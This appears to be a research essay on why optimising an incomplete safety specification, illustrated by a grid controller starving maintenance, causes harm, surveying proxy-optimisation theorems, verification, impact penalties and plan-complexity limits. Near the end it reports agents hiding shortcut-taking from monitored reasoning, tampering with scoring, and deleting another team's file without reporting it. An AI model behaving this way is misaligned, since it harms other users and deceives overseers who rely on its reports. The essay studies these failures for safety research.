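The system spends nothing on maintenance because every unit spent there could have produced more electricity, and its certificate is still valid. Setting a minimum for maintenance spending helps, while a stricter limit on reserve power doesn't. But if the budget also had to cover operator training and nobody had thought to set a minimum for that, training would get nothing.

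The system would also cut reserve power to exactly four units if it started with more. Designers therefore shouldn't expect any safety margin beyond what the specification requires.

Omitted variables are safer when the task depends on them. If a neglected electrical transformer would fail within the hour and reduce sales, the system would maintain it. But if the system's objective covers only that hour, it has no reason to prevent a failure next year. Shortening the system's horizon therefore removes its reason to prevent later harm as well as its reason to cause it.

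### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this kind of neglect is general, and worked out when it becomes disastrous. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, such as reserve power and maintenance, each with a lower bound. People's true utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
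- Resources are limited. A continuous cost function, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero.
- The AI system's objective, called the proxy, is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
- The system keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

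In this model, a certificate raises the lower bound on an attribute. Requiring four units of reserve power raises its bound from zero to four, and the result then gives exactly the allocation in the table.

An attribute at its lower bound is not always a disaster, so the main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. Consider all the states that meet the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this set is compact for every u if and only if the following is true:

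For any utility level u, any such proxy and any attribute k that the proxy omits, if the lower bound of k is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

Compact means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you move far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. This is true, for example, if people care less and less about an attribute, relative to its cost, as they get more of it, and some technical conditions also hold.

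Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each at five. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started from a state with high diversity and well-being, and found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

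NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) mentions reviewers' doubts about how well the results apply to real systems. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines the conditions more closely and finds them too weak in one way and too strong in another. They are too weak because they don't show that true utility will fall in any particular case. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. A system that maximises x alone ends with a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if it started at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2), where it is 4.

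The conditions are too strong because they exclude any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can also do great damage there. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When this condition holds, if the process settles on a final state, that state is worse than the starting point. The power company meets the condition if a grid with no maintenance would be worse than today's grid however much electricity the company sold, which is plausible.

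Neither version specifies how fast the harm would develop. A one-hour certificate limits how much the system can reduce maintenance in that hour, but over thousands of renewals the system can keep reducing it towards the same outcome.

### A specification as a constraint or as an objective

The theorem applies to an objective that the system can always improve, which here is sales. The requirement for four units of reserve power is different because it is a constraint, and a plan gains nothing by exceeding it.

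Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish safety specifications from the reward functions common in machine learning. A specification can be a bounded reward function, but it can also be a rule about the order of events or about what would have happened otherwise, which reward functions usually can't express. It can't be an unbounded score for the state of the world, because a system could never fully satisfy it and would always be under pressure to raise the score.

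The example shows that a satisfiable certificate isn't enough. The system fully satisfies the requirement for reserve power but still neglects maintenance because its task has no limit. The task must therefore be satisfiable too. If the company asks for at least three units of electricity to sell, the system can meet both requirements without neglecting maintenance.

However, it may not do so. There are ten ways to divide the budget in whole units with at least four for reserve power and three for sales. Four of them give maintenance nothing, and the average for maintenance across all ten is one unit. A system that chose among them at random would usually leave maintenance worse off than it is today, but it would have no reason to prefer the most damaging allocations.

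Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a proxy for harm can work well in normal conditions and fail when a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI system is good at planning. This weakens the case for certifying only a few coarse variables, unless designers also limit the task.

### An incomplete specification and an unsound model

A specification that leaves out transformer wear places no limit on it. If the world model also omits wear, the frequency guarantee itself can become unreliable. Definition 3.1's remedy is conservative over-approximation, which means using a world model that allows for more than can really happen. This helps only with the second problem.

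Suppose the frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of its standard value. The model allows for changes in demand that could move it by 0.3 hertz, so the verifier approves the dispatch. But a worn transformer could fail during the hour and move the frequency by a further 0.25 hertz, for a total of 0.55. The real grid could then violate the specification even though the certificate is valid relative to the model.

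Engineers can repair this without modelling wear in detail by allowing any one transformer in the model to fail at any moment. The verifier then calculates a worst case of 0.55 hertz and rejects the dispatch until it includes enough reserve power to keep the total below 0.5. The new model is a sound abstraction as long as no more than one transformer fails at once.

Including transformer failures in the model protects the frequency when they happen, but the AI system still wears the transformers out as fast as before, because the specification doesn't limit wear. To protect the transformers, the specification has to limit wear too, for example by capping each transformer's temperature.

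A harm that the specification omits can also make a sound model unsound later. In a grid with 100 transformers that each fail independently about once in 50 years, the chance that two or more fail in the same hour is about one in 38 million. Engineers might reasonably ignore that chance if the permitted risk δ is one in a million. If years of neglect make failures ten times as frequent, the chance rises a hundredfold to about one in 380,000, which exceeds δ even though nobody has changed the model or made a mistake in a proof.

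Adding more variables to the specification helps, but the list may never be complete. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. Young therefore recommends physical limits that work whatever the software does. One example is a fuse that disconnects an overheated transformer, though it too protects only against a danger that an engineer anticipated.

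### Capping the required probability of success

Dalrymple's cap on the score, for example at a 98% chance of success, can protect variables the specification leaves out because it stops the system from using more and more resources to become slightly more certain.

Suppose the power company has promised to supply a factory, and each unit spent on this task cuts the chance of failure to a quarter of what it was. Three units give a 98.4% chance of success. Without a cap, the system would also take all three units from maintenance to raise that chance to 99.98%, but with a cap at 98%, it would gain nothing by taking them.

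The cap works less well when failure is dangerous. A 2% chance of failure may be acceptable for one factory's supply, but a 2% chance each hour that the grid's frequency leaves its range would mean about 175 failures a year. Reducing the chance to one in a million, at the same rate of improvement, would take about ten units, the whole budget. A cap therefore leaves room for omitted variables only when an acceptable chance of success takes few units.

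### Penalising departures from the status quo

A penalty for changing the world could protect maintenance even if nobody had set a limit on maintenance. Suppose the system gains one point for each unit of electricity for sale and loses β points for each unit by which anything else differs from today. Moving one unit from maintenance to sales gains one point and loses β points, so any β above 1 protects maintenance.

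This works only if the world model includes maintenance. If it doesn't, the calculated departure is zero, and changing β has no effect. The penalty can therefore compensate for a variable missing from the specification, but not if the model omits it too.

*Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem of limiting impact into choosing a default world for comparison, choosing a measure of change, and predicting an action's effects. A useful measure has to reflect which changes people care about, so choosing one still requires specifying some of their values. It may be easier, though, to list the things that should stay roughly the same than to say how much each one is worth.

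### Knightian uncertainty about people

Checking the specification against a whole set of possible human behaviours keeps the model easy to inspect, since nobody has to predict what people will do. It is also a form of over-approximation, so if the set includes reacting too late or pressing the wrong button, the frequency guarantee doesn't depend on the operators' skill.

The same feature can hide damage to people. If the model assumes that operators may be of no help, losing their skills leaves the worst case unchanged, so the loss would not make verification fail. The assumption makes the certificate for the frequency more trustworthy but does not protect the operators' skills. Dalrymple's idea is to combine this uncertainty with a penalty for departures, so that the system leaves people alone, but there is still no workable measure of departure.

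### Path-specific objectives

One reader of Dalrymple's proposal suggested calculating the system's score as if certain variables had kept their normal values, whatever the system actually did to them. This is called a path-specific objective because it ignores any benefit that reaches the score through those variables.

Suppose the grid controller could sell more electricity by persuading operators to intervene less. Under a path-specific objective, engineers would calculate its sales as if the operators had intervened as often as they do now, so the controller would gain nothing by persuading them.

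The reader acknowledged that the system would also have no incentive to keep those variables the same. If the most profitable dispatch happened to leave operators without practice, the score would not penalize it. The method is useful against manipulation of a known target but does little about side effects. It does nothing about variables that nobody has identified, because designers have to know which variables to treat this way.

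### Limits on plan complexity

Dalrymple also proposed limiting and penalising the complexity of plans that leave containment, to prevent a very capable system from hiding a message, or part of another AI system, inside a plan.

A limit on how much information the system's plans can contain has to apply to the total over time, like a limit on how much data an AI agent can send out. A dispatch for 1,000 power stations and batteries, with 256 possible settings each, contains up to 1,000 bytes. At one dispatch a minute, the system could send out about half a gigabyte in a year. A tight limit also leaves the system fewer plans to choose from (a ten-bit plan allows only 1,024 options), which makes it harder for the system to pick one whose dangers the verifier can't predict.

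Neglect doesn't need a complicated plan, though. An instruction to spend four, zero and six units is as short as one to spend four, three and three. A penalty on complexity could even favour neglect, since a plan to cancel all maintenance is shorter than a good maintenance schedule.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact measure

Existing defences work best when designers know what they want to protect. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed tracking so many coarse variables that any large change would affect at least one. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought constraining a superintelligent system would take millions or even billions of such variables.

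The system maximises

u − μR,

where u is its score for the task, R is its impact and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The score u has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so the system can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain. Let X mean that someone has turned the system on, and let v be one possible combination of values for all the variables. Then

R = max over v of | P(v | X) − P(v | not X) |.

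The measure compares probabilities, so it can leave out butterfly effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for an undecided voter, whose choice then settles a very close election. If the system couldn't have predicted the result, the breakfast hardly changes the probabilities and counts as low impact.

This approach is attractive for dealing with omitted variables because designers don't have to name everything they care about. Even if nobody lists transformer maintenance, ending it would affect sales of spare parts, technicians' wages and insurance claims. With enough variables, some would probably reflect the change. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the system only has to estimate how likely their values are.

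However, the formula can give a serious harm a tiny impact score. Suppose 40 yes-or-no variables behave like independent coin tosses, and one more shows whether the hospitals have power. Turning the system on is certain to cut the power, which otherwise stays on. Each possible combination of the 40 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a trillion, so R, which takes only the largest difference in probability, is also about one in a trillion. Adding more unpredictable variables makes R even smaller. Adding up the differences instead would give 2, the highest possible impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their measure could work, and some such change seems necessary.

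Setting μ is also difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the system does nothing, and reduce it until the system acts. But the first action might already be dangerous, because there may be no value of μ at which the system acts safely. Even news that the system had acted might affect economic policy or the development of AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the content of the system's output from the penalty, but acknowledge that the output could then be dangerous. For a grid controller, the output is the dispatch, which a certificate is meant to check. The penalty might therefore be used to discourage other forms of influence while the verifier checks the dispatch.

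The low-impact measure R is not a certificate, because the AI system calculates it from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if the system changed how it makes those predictions. They also note that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. A verifier would have to bound R independently, and current methods for verifying learned controllers already struggle with a handful of variables.

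### Revising the specification between periods

Renewing a certificate lets people add variables they had missed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, regularly changing the proxy can prevent the decline in true utility that a fixed proxy causes. At the start of each interval, people choose a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. True utility rises during that interval, provided that the system changes the world slowly enough and does not waste resources.

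The condition about waste is essential because, without it, the system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest choice would be to turn the system off immediately. People must also remain able to change the proxy without the system obstructing them.

Neth objects that this remedy assumes people can measure every attribute and know how much it matters, when they use proxies because they can't. Stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse is less demanding, but Neth notes that the effects may be delayed and that a decline may have other causes. If transformer wear takes six months to show up in inspections, the verifier will have issued about 4,380 hourly certificates by then.

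AI systems could help find the gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose specifications, criticise existing ones and generate cases where two candidates conflict. For the power company, such a system might show engineers two plans that have the same certificate but very different maintenance budgets, so that they can judge whether both are acceptable. This seems more practical than trying to write a complete specification in advance, though engineers can reject a bad plan only if the simulation shows them what is wrong with it.

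### Evidence from current AI systems

Recent tests show that AI systems exploit gaps in what their developers measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced what the model wrote about shortcuts, but not its use of them.

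Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

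If those features reliably indicate the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. The penalty covered the visible reasoning but not the behaviour that mattered. An incomplete objective would produce this pattern, though one small run can't show how common it is.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each model attempted every variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a goal and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Cheating rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's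 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Free space was the measured goal, and the specification left out the other team's work.

The wide range shows that cheating is not inevitable and that developers can reduce it a great deal. But even a rate of 0.8% is 8,000 times a δ of one in a million. Such tests can also miss cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases.

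Neither Google's run nor Gray Swan's test used a verifier to check the models' actions against a world model before they took effect, and nobody had proved a bound on the probability of a violation. Google's penalty was part of a training objective, so incurring it only lowered the model's score on that attempt, whereas a verifier would block an action that broke the specification. A verified rule against deleting files in use would have stopped the agent in Gray Swan's example, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

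To test this directly, researchers could put a capable agent behind a verifier that has a sound model of a small simulated grid, and leave maintenance out of the specification. They could then compare how fast the transformers wear out with and without the certificate. Repeating the test with a task the agent can complete would show whether such tasks relieve the pressure on maintenance as much as Dalrymple and colleagues expect.
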